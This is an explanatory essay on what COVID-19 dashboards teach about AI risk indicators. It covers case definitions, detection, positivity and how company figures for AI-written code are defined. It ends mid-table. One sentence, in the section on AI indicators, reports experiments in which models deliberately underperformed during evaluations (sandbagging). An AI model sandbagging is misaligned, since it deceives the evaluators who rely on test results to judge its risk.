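# What COVID-19 dashboards teach about choosing indicators of AI risk

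## How a dashboard turns events into a headline number

A public dashboard is a web page that shows a few key numbers about a situation and updates them regularly, usually with maps and charts. Dashboards became familiar to most people during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments and universities used them to publish counts of cases and deaths. Researchers, companies and governments now publish similar numbers about artificial intelligence to show how fast AI systems are improving and how dangerous they may be. Nobody can see every infection in a country or measure the risk from an AI system directly, so people in both fields rely on indicators, which are published numbers that stand in for what they can't observe. A dashboard's headline indicators are the one or few numbers that it shows first and that the public and officials act on.

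Ivanković, Barbazza and colleagues (2021), in *Features Constituting Actionable COVID-19 Dashboards*, counted a page as a COVID-19 dashboard if it reported key indicators of the pandemic, visualised data, was updated regularly and was publicly available online. In July 2020 they assessed 158 dashboards covering 53 countries. Governments had built 100 of the dashboards. Almost all (155) showed epidemiological indicators such as new cases, but only seven covered social and economic effects and only two covered behaviour. Thirty-nine gave no source for their data, and only 31 included text explaining the quality and meaning of their figures. The same research network later warned, in *Exploring Changes to the Actionability of COVID-19 Dashboards*, that a dashboard can mislead people, incite panic or be ignored if its indicators are not chosen carefully.

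### The Johns Hopkins dashboard

An engineering group at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore built the best-known dashboard without having planned to supply the world's case count. *What Happens When the World's Most Popular COVID-19 Dashboard Can't Get Data?* (Barone, 2021) traces the idea to 21 January 2020, when the graduate student Ensheng Dong told Lauren Gardner, an associate professor, that he had been tracking the new coronavirus. They decided to map the roughly 500 cases recorded worldwide, and the map was live the next morning. Gardner expected a few dozen users. By mid-February the site had a million different visitors a day. When Vice President Mike Pence toured the US government's COVID-19 operations centre at the end of that month, the dashboard was projected on one wall, with the worldwide count of 82,548 cases in red.

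The page showed confirmed cases, deaths and recoveries. *An interactive web-based dashboard to track COVID-19 in real time* (Dong, Du and Gardner, 2020) describes how the team collected these figures. Until the end of January the team collected everything by hand and updated the map about twice a day. From 1 February a semi-automated feed took running totals every 15 minutes from DXY, a Chinese online platform for medical professionals that pooled media and government reports. DXY often lagged for places outside mainland China, so the team watched Twitter and online news for new cases there, confirmed the numbers with health authorities and typed them in. By July 2020, according to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*, the team was gathering reports from more than 3,500 locations and updating the page every hour.

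The dashboard could show only what others had already published, so indicators were added as data became available. *Tracking COVID-19 in Real-time* (Gardner, 2020) lists added map layers for active cases, cases relative to population, the case-fatality ratio (deaths divided by confirmed cases) and US testing. The testing figures matter most here, because without them a reader cannot judge whether a rising case count reflects more disease or more testing. On its first day, the dashboard already had the case count as its headline but had no testing figures.

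The team also had to decide which date to assign to each case. The dashboard used the date of report, so a case joined the total when an authority published it, however long ago the patient had fallen ill. *Epidemic Tracking and Forecasting*, by Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, who led a separate tracking project at Carnegie Mellon University, describes other health data that listed cases by the date of the test, the date the laboratory took the specimen, the date the report reached the health authority or, occasionally, the date symptoms began, which is the most informative but often unavailable. Because authorities published at different hours, Gardner's team also had to choose when each day ended. It chose 04:00 GMT, which she called "the least bad chalk line".

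### The counting identity

An infection adds one to a dashboard's total only after it has been detected, classified as a case and reported. If an infected person has no symptoms or cannot find a test, no authority learns of the infection. If she tests positive, the health department compares her result with its case definition, the written criteria for whether an event counts. Barone reports that some US jurisdictions included positive antibody tests in their case counts and others did not. Laboratories were sending results to health departments as emails, faxes and PDF documents, which staff had to process by hand.

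Some infections drop out at each stage, and the published number is whatever remains:

**published count = true events × share detected × share meeting the definition × share reported so far**

The share meeting the definition is a fraction of detected events, and the share reported so far is a fraction of the detected events that meet the definition. This calculation is bookkeeping and involves no epidemiological theory. The public sees the headline number but wants to know how many events actually occurred.

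In a hypothetical city, 10,000 people catch the virus in one week. Tests and doctors find 40% of the infections, or 4,000. The city counts only cases confirmed by a laboratory, which are half of those found, or 2,000. Only half of those records have arrived when the city publishes its figure, so the dashboard shows 1,000. The table shows some ways the following week could turn out.

| What happened | True infections | Share detected | Share meeting the definition | Share reported so far | Published count |
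|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 10,000 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| The virus spread | 20,000 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 2,000 |
| The city opened more test sites | 10,000 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 2,000 |
| The city began to accept doctors' diagnoses | 10,000 | 40% | 100% | 50% | 2,000 |
| Laboratories sent their results promptly | 10,000 | 40% | 50% | 100% | 2,000 |
| Infections halved while detection doubled | 5,000 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 1,000 |

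Four different weeks produce a headline number of 2,000, but the disease changed in only one of them. The bottom row is in a way worse, because the epidemic has shrunk by half while the count has stayed at 1,000, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

Epidemiologists have long known about this problem and call much of it ascertainment. Russell, Golding and colleagues (2020) define ascertainment as the ratio of confirmed symptomatic cases to the true number of people with symptoms. This ratio combines the effects of detection and definition in one figure and leaves out people who never feel ill. They estimated it from cases and deaths reported around the world because confirmed counts may not follow the underlying epidemic.

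The identity does not account for plain mistakes. In mid-April 2020, by Barone's account, a data source added three digits to the figure for Okaloosa County in Florida, multiplying its cases a thousandfold overnight. The identity also cannot explain negative counts, since no combination of shares produces a negative number, yet the United Kingdom reported negative cases in spring 2021 after finding that thousands of people had received false positive results. Backlogs cause trouble for counts by date of report. When a health department clears one, cases from several earlier weeks are added to a single day, and that day's figure can exceed the number of events that took place that day. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani wrote that audits, corrections and cleared backlogs frequently caused "huge artificial spikes and drops". The identity works cleanly for a running total, or for all the events that took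 place in a given period.

### Levels and trends

A level is the number of infections, and a trend is whether that number is rising or falling. The trend is usually easier to get right. If the three shares stay the same from one week to the next, they cancel when the second week's count is divided by the first's, so the ratio of the counts equals the ratio of true infections even though nobody knows the shares. For example, if a city finds only one infection in ten in both weeks, its count will still double when infections double.

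Rosenfeld and Tibshirani also discuss pooling records from hospitals that define a term such as "high blood pressure" differently. They argue that the mismatch matters less when an analyst tracks changes in one place's signal over time than when she interprets the signal's absolute value. By the same logic, comparing levels between places is risky. If two cities have identical epidemics but one detects 80% of infections and the other detects 40%, the first will show twice as many cases.

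All of this assumes that the shares stay constant, and in a pandemic they often don't. If testing expands steadily, so that the share of infections detected rises from 40% to 80% over ten weeks, the published count grows by about 7% a week even if the number of new infections stays the same. A sudden change of definition causes an abrupt jump in the chart that somebody can investigate, but a gradual change in testing looks just like a slow epidemic. Telling the two apart requires a measure that doesn't pass through the same stages, such as excess mortality, which is deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the pandemic.

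### What the AI indicators measure

AI has no settled counterpart to cases and deaths. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists the minimal set of capability indicators that companies should report as a question needing research. The numbers already in circulation differ mainly in how far removed they are from actual harm. Some describe inputs (what developers put into a system), some capabilities (what the system can do), some behaviour (what it tends to do when it has several options), and some harm to people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these behavioural tendencies "propensities" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments. The distinction between capability and behaviour matters and is easy to miss. One model may be able to write a working cyberattack but refuse every time, while a weaker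 model tries whenever someone asks.

Computing power is the main input indicator. Analysts estimate how many calculations went into training a model or how many chips companies own, and some governments have set legal thresholds for the number of training calculations. Computing power is comparatively easy to count, but its link to capability can change. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model's results by using more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count.

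A benchmark score measures capability, usually as the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a system gets right. A time horizon instead measures capability as the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time that skilled humans take to do the task.

Safety tests cover both capability (whether a model can help with a dangerous task) and behaviour (whether it will). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tracks test results from year to year. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models succeeded on over 40% of hour-long software tasks in 2025, up from under 5% in late 2023. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, has built something that looks much more like a pandemic dashboard. Its Risk Index, introduced in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* in December 2025, averages a model's results on six tests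 for high-risk behaviours into one number from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

Of the indicators of AI risk, incident counts come closest to measuring harm. They are tallies of reported cases, collected in public databases, in which an AI system hurt someone or nearly did.

Company-reported automation of research is the hardest to place. It concerns the share of AI development work that AI systems now do, which matters because each generation could then speed up the development of the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop broadly agreed that leading companies were already using their own systems in this way. The public figure is typically a share of code. For example, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's statement that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. The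 paper favours a wider set of metrics, including how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs and how much of its research budget goes to capital. It argues that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. Similarly, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one AI company only half marks for risk monitoring because capability levels were the only risk indicator the company tracked.

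Of these indicators, incident counts fit the counting identity directly. Benchmark scores and safety-test results don't count events, but the stages have fairly close analogues for them. Detection corresponds to whether testers brought out everything the model can do. Bengio and colleagues note experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging. Definition corresponds to the choice of tasks and the criteria for success. Delay occurs because leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public, so a published score may describe a model that its developer has already surpassed.

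### Harm that has not happened yet

The analogy between the two fields is weakest at the first term of the identity. Infections happen whether or not anyone records them, so there is a true number that later studies can try to estimate. Much of the concern about AI is about harm that has not occurred, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design, or the loss of human control over AI systems. If the number of true events is zero, the published count is zero whatever the shares are, so a dashboard of AI catastrophes would correctly show zero until the first one occurred.

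Some AI harms are already occurring. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, although systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Like infections in the early weeks of 2020, these harms can be counted, but the share detected is unknown. For risks that may come with future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

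Indicators of inputs, capabilities and behaviour are attractive because they can change before any harm occurs. But they require an extra inference, from the measured quantity to the harm, which is hard to check. An epidemiologist in 2020 could compare this month's deaths with last month's cases and learn how one led to the other. There has been no series of AI catastrophes to compare with benchmark scores. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict even how useful or risky a system will be in ordinary use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

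Governments have to make decisions about AI even though its capabilities change quickly and evidence about its risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess, a predicament that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work or that do damage, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed in the meantime. The difficulty arises partly because researchers cannot yet reliably predict or explain what a model will do, and partly because developers know things about their systems that outsiders do not. Major legislation also usually takes years, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month. In July 2026 the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, warned that clear evidence may arrive only when it is too late to act on it. A health department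 that doubted a rise in COVID-19 cases could wait a few weeks to see whether hospital admissions and deaths followed. For the gravest AI risks, waiting for that kind of confirmation would mean waiting for the harm that the indicator was meant to prevent.

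## Definitions: what is counted as a case, a death or AI-written code

Officials can change one term of the counting identity, the share of detected events that meet the definition, overnight by rewriting a document. China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020, so a line drawn through the daily counts from those weeks joins several different quantities.

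### Seven definitions in seven weeks

The first version of the case definition was very narrow. A patient needed a link to Wuhan or to one of its wet markets, plus four clinical signs of viral pneumonia. A laboratory then had to sequence the whole genome of the virus in a sample from the patient's airways. Criteria like these are suited to finding the source of an outbreak but work badly for measuring its size, because they excluded people who had mild illness or caught the virus elsewhere.

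*Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared the seven versions and estimated how much the main changes raised the share of infections that became confirmed cases. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals: under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside them.

| Version | In force (2020) | Main change | Effect on the share of infections counted |
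|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15–17 January | First national definition | Starting point |
| 2 | 18–21 January | Failed antibiotic treatment no longer necessary; PCR tests allowed as well as sequencing | 7.1 times version 1 (4.8–10.9) |
| 3 | 22–26 January | New grading of severe cases only | None |
| 4 | 27 January–3 February | Links to other affected areas allowed; two clinical signs enough instead of three | 2.8 times version 2 (1.9–4.2) |
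| 5 | 4–17 February | In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, chest imaging enough without a virus test | 4.2 times version 4 (2.6–7.3) |
| 6 | 18 February–2 March | End of Hubei's special category | No estimate |
| 7 | From 3 March | Antibody tests allowed | No estimate |

Multiplied together, the three factors imply that version 5 captured more than 80 times as large a share of infections as version 1.

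Nobody had recorded these factors at the time, so Tsang and colleagues inferred them from the curve of confirmed cases, arranged by the date symptoms began. They fitted a model in which infections grew exponentially until the lockdowns that started on 23 January and shrank afterwards, and in which each new definition could multiply the share of infections counted. A new definition could also affect the count of cases whose symptoms had begun up to ten days before it, since doctors would apply it to people who had fallen ill earlier but had not yet come for a diagnosis. Where the curve bent upwards around a change of definition, the researchers attributed the bend to the new definition.

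The study estimates that China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February (161,000–359,000), rather than the 55,508 it reported, if version 5 had applied from the beginning and laboratories had had enough tests. The gap was proportionally widest at the start: only 114 confirmed patients in Wuhan had fallen ill by 1 January, whereas about 11,000 would have met the version 5 definition.

The estimate of 232,000 is much less certain than it looks. Laboratories were expanding their testing in the same weeks, and a model based on bends in the case curve will attribute some of the effect of extra testing to the change in definition. Tsang and colleagues also assumed that each change had the same effect everywhere in China, although the most important part of version 5 applied only in Hubei. Assuming that definitions reach back 15 days instead of ten raises the estimate to 253,000. These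 problems don't put the direction of the effect in doubt, and even the low end of the interval is nearly three times the reported figure.

### Why growth rates add

The new definitions also made the epidemic look faster than it was. Suppose that infections grow at a rate *r* per day and the share counted grows at a rate *q*. After *t* days, infections have multiplied by e^(*rt*) and the share counted by e^(*qt*). The published count is the product of the two, so it has multiplied by e^((*r*+*q*)*t*). The rates simply add up:

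**apparent growth = true growth + growth in the share counted**

In Wuhan before 23 January, reported cases grew at a rate of 0.15 a day. Tsang and colleagues adjusted for changes in the case definition and estimated the true rate at 0.08. The remaining 0.07, nearly half of the reported rate, came from counting a growing share of cases. Wuhan's false growth was therefore about 7% a day, while the city in the earlier example, which steadily expanded its testing, had about 7% a week.

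The time an epidemic takes to double is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, so an error in the rate also makes the doubling time wrong. Across Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of China, doubling times were 3.6 to 4.5 days using the uncorrected curves and 7.0 to 8.7 days using the corrected ones.

The error also affects estimates calculated from the growth rate, such as the basic reproduction number, which is how many people one case infects at the start of an outbreak. Using an average of 7.5 days between one person's symptoms and those of the person they infect, Tsang and colleagues got 1.8 to 2.0 from the corrected rates and 2.8 to 3.5 from the uncorrected ones. To stop an epidemic, a government has to prevent half of all transmissions if the reproduction number is 2 and more than 70% if it is 3.5, which could mean much harsher restrictions.

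The rule also applies when an epidemic is shrinking, when a broader definition can make infections appear to rise. After the lockdown, infections in Wuhan fell at a rate of about 0.15 a day. A definition that multiplies the share counted by 4.2 cancels nearly ten days of decline at that rate. Version 5 arrived in February, when infections were already falling, so it raised the count while the control measures were working. Suthar, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries*, date the switch in the reported count to 12 February and attribute more than 15,000 additional cases to it.

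### England's 28-day rule

What a definition measures can also change while its wording stays the same. From April 2020 Public Health England, the agency that then ran disease surveillance, counted the death of anyone in England who had ever tested positive for the virus. It chose this measure to avoid underestimating deaths. The rule was quick to apply and needed no judgement about causes, because a computer could match positive tests to a list of deaths.

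However, a man who tested positive in April, recovered and died of heart disease in July also counted as a COVID-19 death. In spring, when the virus was killing hundreds of people a day, such cases hardly affected the total. By summer the virus was killing far fewer people, but the list of people who had once tested positive kept getting longer. If 250,000 people had tested positive and 1% of them died each year from all causes, about seven would die each day. Under the old rule, those seven deaths a day would have kept counting as COVID-19 deaths even after the virus had disappeared.

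On 12 August the agency changed its headline figure to deaths within 28 days of a first positive test. This cut the UK total from 46,706 to 41,329. All 5,377 deaths removed were in England, whose total fell by 13%, from 42,072 to 36,695. Recent figures fell by a much larger proportion. *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths* (Heneghan and Oke, 2020) calculates that the change reduced England's death count for July from 2,086 to 574. The count reported on 11 August would have been 11 instead of 100.

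The agency explained its decision in *Behind the headlines* (2020), a blog post that now belongs to its successor, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). It said that reviewers had examined all 41,598 deaths reported up to 3 August among people who had tested positive, and found that 88% had occurred within 28 days of the test. The daily figures had also recently risen well above the number of deaths that doctors were certifying as COVID-19. A common rule would also make figures from the four UK nations comparable, since Scotland, for example, had always counted only deaths within 28 days.

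The 28-day limit misclassified many deaths, though any cut-off will misclassify some. Of the deaths it excluded, 54% had COVID-19 on the death certificate. The agency therefore began to publish a broader indicator as well, which included every death within 60 days of a positive test and any later death with COVID-19 on the certificate. Under that definition England's toll fell by only 1,668, so the totals under two defensible definitions differed by 3,709 deaths.

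Public Health England's revision cut the death toll by thousands in a day, and suspicion of it is partly justified, because the new total was a worse measure of how many people the virus had killed. Even the old total was lower than the number of death certificates that mentioned COVID-19, since many people had died of the disease without ever being tested. But people mostly used the daily number to judge whether deaths were rising or falling, and the new rule made it much better for that. In August, a reader would have seen about a hundred deaths under the old rule on a day when there were 11 under the new one. A revision that lowers a toll can be sound if it makes the number better for its main use, and if the people who make it publish their evidence and keep a fuller count for other purposes, as Public Health England did.

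### Comparing countries

The four nations of the UK agreed on a rule, but countries in general did not. Suthar and colleagues looked up the case definitions of the 25 countries with the most reported cases, which accounted for about 85% of the world's total in October 2020. All 25 required a diagnostic test for a confirmed case. Eighteen specified a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, and seven did not specify the type. Ten countries also accepted antigen tests, which are faster but miss more infections. Eight included symptoms in the definition, and Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Turkey counted a positive test only if the patient also met the criteria for a suspected case. Nine had no category for probable cases, so a patient with typical symptoms and a known exposure but no test result might be counted in one country but not in another.

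The World Health Organization (WHO) had published standard definitions, but it told countries to adapt them to their own circumstances, and nearly all of them did. This was often reasonable, since a country short of laboratory supplies can't use a definition that depends on them, but it makes countries harder to rank against each other. Suthar and colleagues give an older example from the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. The Netherlands had nine suspected cases and no probable ones by its own definition, but 21 suspected cases and two probable ones when the WHO's latest definition was applied to the same records.

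A narrow definition can also keep people from discovering that it is too narrow. In early 2020, doctors in Nottingham, England, could refer patients for a test only if they met criteria that included travel or contact with a known case. Researchers later tested stored samples from patients who had not qualified and found several infections, most of them acquired locally. The official data at the time could hardly have shown that the virus was spreading in the city, because people who caught it there without known contact with a case didn't qualify for a test. A database of AI incidents faces a similar risk if its definition of an incident covers only the kinds of harm that people already expect.

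### What counts as AI-written code

Each company that announces how much of its code AI writes chooses its own definition. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. This meant code that AI generated and engineers then approved, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals and found an average of 42% for 2025, but it asked about code that AI had "generated or significantly assisted".

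Six months after Pichai's statement, the news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Readers who saw only the first finding might conclude that programmers had little left to do, while those who saw only the second might conclude that AI was doing little by itself. Both findings can be true because the first counts the code AI wrote and the second counts the changes that needed human involvement.

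Suppose a team adds 10,000 lines of code in a week, in 100 commits. (A commit is a set of edits that a programmer or an AI system saves to the shared code in one step.) AI produces 7,500 of the lines. People make 10 of the commits without AI, AI makes 12 without people, and both contribute to the other 78. While the programmers type, an AI tool shows them 2,000 suggestions, and they accept 600.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Headline figure |
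|---|---|---|
| Lines | AI-written lines ÷ all new lines | 75% |
| Commits | Commits with any AI-written code ÷ all commits | 90% |
| Accepted suggestions | Suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown | 30% |
| Unassisted changes | Commits that AI completed alone ÷ all commits | 12% |

A company could truthfully report any of these four figures, and switching between them would look like a sharp rise or fall in automation.

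Counting lines gives more weight to long-winded code and treats a line in a routine test the same as one that fixes a difficult bug. It also leaves out the work of deciding what to build. The share of commits with any AI-written code soon approaches 100%, since one line is enough to qualify, and then it can't measure further progress. Counting accepted suggestions made sense for autocomplete tools, but it includes text that the programmer deletes a minute later and misses the work of AI agents that edit whole files without asking for approval of each line.

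Unassisted changes come closest to what people mean when they worry about AI building its own successors, but this measure depends on what counts as assistance. If an engineer's approval counted as assistance, a company whose engineers approve all AI-written code would have to report zero. The measure also depends on which tasks engineers give to AI systems. Engineers assign harder work as the systems improve, so the unassisted share could stay flat while the systems become much more capable.

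Other companies use other units. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them. That denominator includes only tasks that somebody thought worth delegating, so it favours the agents more than a denominator of all research tasks would. According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic has announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work. Ranking the three companies by 46%, 26% and DeepMind's implied 12% would be a mistake, because nobody outside the companies could convert one of these figures into another.

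Even when its definition stays fixed, the share of code written by AI may be a poor measure of the speed of research. Google's rise from 50% to 75% could mean, for example, that the total amount of new code stayed the same and people wrote half as much of it, or that people wrote as much as before and AI tripled its output, doubling the total. In the second case, whether the company has made more progress depends on what the extra code is for.

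Writing code is also only part of research. If it takes up 30% of the time in a project and AI reduces that to nothing, the project finishes only about 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that the company expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) listed "lines of code changed" as one of several measures of output, next to experiments and an index of model capability, which is a better way to present a line count than as a headline.

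The same ambiguity affects broader claims. Google's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development in October, while also finding that some components were becoming automated. On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Under that definition, a laboratory can have a lot of recursive self-improvement without any measured acceleration. The wording doesn't show whether the two statements describe the same facts or the company's assessment changed in a few weeks.

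### A survey question that nearly doubled AI adoption

Businesses' use of AI is a clearer example, because the US Census Bureau changed one phrase in a regular survey and little else. Every two weeks, the bureau asks a representative sample of firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they have recently used AI. In November 2025 it replaced the phrase "in producing goods or services" in that question with "any of its business functions".

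Measured adoption jumped from about 10% of firms to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, not to a sudden rush to adopt AI. Firms that used AI for marketing, administration or finance could now answer yes. The new series then stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

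The rule about growth rates shows how badly the change of question could mislead. Nathan Goldschlag notes in the newsletter of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, that adoption under the old question rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. At that pace, about 4% growth a month, going from 10% to 17% would have taken more than a year. A chart that joins the two series makes that growth appear to have happened in a few weeks.

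European data support the economists' explanation. The main European survey gives firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. Of the firms that do, about 21% use AI in production and 35% in marketing and sales. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it for production.

That comparison also suggests that the new American question still misses much of firms' AI use. In early 2025 about 7% of US firms reported using AI in production. If the European relationship held in the United States, about 34% would have been using it for some purpose, twice the share found with the reworded question. The economists suspect that respondents recall more uses when given a list of specific technologies than when asked a general question. The extrapolation may also be wrong, since American firms may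 use AI differently from European ones.

Before its narrow question was changed, the business survey put AI adoption at 5% to 7% of firms, while surveys of American workers suggested that 35% to 40% used AI at work. Several early papers cited the low figure as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through businesses. Economists then tried to explain the gap between workers and firms, but those at the St. Louis Fed concluded that most of it wasn't real.

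### Keeping both series

When a definition changes, publishing the old and new series side by side for a while lets readers see how much of a change in the numbers comes from the definition. This is a better safeguard than keeping the original definition, which would not have helped in any of these cases. China's first definition would have missed most of the epidemic, England's original death count would have become meaningless, and the Census Bureau's old question left out most of what businesses do with AI.

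A dashboard should at least mark the series break, the point at which earlier and later values stop being comparable. The Federal Reserve (2026) marks it in a note beneath its chart of AI adoption. Dror Poleg's chart of the same survey shows the break more clearly, with a separate line for each wording of the question. Marking the break stops people from reading the jump as growth, but it doesn't show what the old question would have found in 2026. To measure that, the Census Bureau would have had to keep asking some firms the old question for several months.

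An overlap also has to last long enough to show whether the relationship between the two series is stable. In England, the 28-day definition kept 87% of all deaths up to August 2020 but only 28% of those in July. Multiplying the old July figures by 0.87 to convert them would have given more than three times the right number. Public Health England could instead recalculate the whole series because it held a record for every person who had tested positive. China's published totals did not allow that, so Tsang and colleagues had to reconstruct the missing series with a model, which gave an interval from 161,000 to 359,000.

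AI companies are closer to Public Health England's position. Software teams normally keep a dated history of every change to their code. If a company that has been announcing its share of AI-written lines also recorded who or what made each change, it could calculate the share of unassisted changes for the same months and publish both figures.

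## Detection: how testing and reporting effort change the count

Only infections found by a test or a doctor can be counted, however a case is defined. During the pandemic, the share of infections detected, or detection rate, depended mainly on how many tests a country had and who was eligible for them.

### From scarce tests to home tests

When the virus first spread in the United States, laboratories detected almost none of the infections. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* compares a simulation of the epidemic with reported cases and estimates that laboratories had detected 9 of every 1,000 infections by 8 March 2020 and 17 of every 1,000 by 14 March. The 90% intervals are 1 to 35 and 2 to 55, so the near-doubling in six days may not be real. Even at the highest of these values, testing missed more than nine in ten infections.

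Expanded testing then caught a larger share of infections. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states* (Chitwood, Russi and colleagues, 2022) estimates infections from reported cases and deaths. It finds that the median state detected an estimated 13.2% of its infections from March to May 2020, and that the national rate ranged from 24% to 35% between September and the end of the year. At those rates, the same number of infections would have produced roughly two to two and a half times as many reported cases in autumn as in spring. A chart of US case counts therefore makes the spring wave look far too small next to the winter one. Case counts are also misleading for comparing states, whose estimated spring detection rates ranged from 3.2% to 39.7%.

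Some of that improvement may come from the method. The model infers infections from deaths, using an assumed risk of death per infection that couldn't change as the virus reached different age groups. If infections shifted towards younger people, who rarely die of the disease, the model would have missed some later infections and made detection look better than it was. But English data, like the American estimates, suggest that detection did improve. *The local burden of disease during the first wave of the COVID-19 epidemic in England* puts detection at 17.5% over the first wave as a whole and at 25% in May and June 2020, after testing had expanded.

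Increasing the supply of tests didn't help detect infections in people who weren't eligible for one. Suthar and colleagues checked the testing rules of 25 countries in January 2021 and found that nine still tested only people with symptoms. Another eight tested people without symptoms only if they had been exposed to a case, and the remaining eight had neither condition. Many infected people never feel ill, so the strictest countries had little chance of finding them.

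In early 2022 the US government began to distribute home tests in huge numbers without a central system for collecting the results. Test sites had to report to health departments, but people who tested positive at home did not. Park, Marcus and colleagues (2023), in *Unreported SARS-CoV-2 Home Testing and Test Positivity*, asked volunteers in a long-running study where they had taken their tests. The share taken at home rose from about 60% in March 2022 to more than 80% in August. These volunteers were probably keener on testing than most Americans. White, younger and better-off participants were more likely to test at home, so the official count missed a larger share of positive tests in these groups.

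Santillana, Uslu and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking COVID-19 Infections Using Survey Data on Rapid At-Home Tests*, estimated how many infections went uncounted this way. About every six weeks, they ran an online survey that asked about positive tests, reaching more than 300,000 adults in total. The answers implied 79 million test-confirmed infections from February 2022 to the start of 2023, while official sources reported 25 million. The official count therefore missed about two-thirds of test-confirmed infections, as well as the infections nobody tested for.

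The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because people chose to join the survey panel and other surveys produced different estimates. For January to mid-March 2022, Santillana and colleagues' data implied 1.1 million infections in all of New York state. *"Boosting" Surveillance for a More Impactful Public Health Response* reports an estimate of 1.8 million infected adults in New York City alone, where the health department had recorded 552,084 cases.

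For anyone following the epidemic, losing the trend was worse than the undercount, since a steady undercount would still have shown whether infections were rising or falling. The official count and the survey had a correlation of 0.96 until January 2022 (1 would be a perfect match), but only 0.55 afterwards. Measurements of the virus in wastewater suggest that the official count was the one that had gone wrong, since in the later period they had a correlation of 0.89 with the survey and 0.31 with the official count.

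### Test positivity

Officials could adjust case counts for the amount of testing by dividing positive results by the number of tests, which gives test positivity. If a city doubles its tests and its cases double too, positivity stays the same, so the extra cases don't look like a growing epidemic. But this works only if the newly tested people are as likely to be infected as the people the city was already testing, and usually they aren't. *Better public decisions on COVID-19* describes two groups who take tests: people who fear they are infected, who raise positivity, and people who have to prove they aren't, who lower it.

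Suppose a city tests 1,000 ill people in a week and 200 are positive, a positivity of 20%. The next week it tests another 1,000 ill people with the same result, but it also starts to screen workers and students who feel well. Of the 4,000 screening tests, 40 (1%) are positive. The city now has 240 positives from 5,000 tests. Positivity has dropped to 4.8% and the case count has risen by a fifth, although infections have not changed. Someone reading a dashboard with both numbers could conclude from positivity that the epidemic was shrinking fast, or from the case count that it was growing.

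Dilution can also hide a rise in infections. If infections had risen by half in the second week, so that 30% of the ill people and 1.5% of the screened people tested positive, overall positivity would have been 7.2%, far below the original 20%. The city could avoid this problem by publishing a separate rate for ill people, which would have stayed at 20% if infections were flat and risen to 30% if they grew by half.

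Health departments also used positivity to judge whether they were testing enough, reasoning that a high rate means only the most obvious cases are getting tests. In Chitwood and colleagues' estimates, detection was generally lower where positivity was higher, but the correlation was weak (−0.36), so a state could not have used positivity to work out what share of its infections it was finding.

Health departments didn't agree on how to calculate percent positivity. *Understanding Percent Positivity*, from Public Health Madison & Dane County, a local health department in Wisconsin, applies three formulas to two groups. Each group has ten people, some of whom took more than one test.

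| Formula | Group A: 2 people positive; 3 of 11 tests positive | Group B: 3 people positive; 4 of 13 tests positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests ÷ all tests | 27% | 31% |
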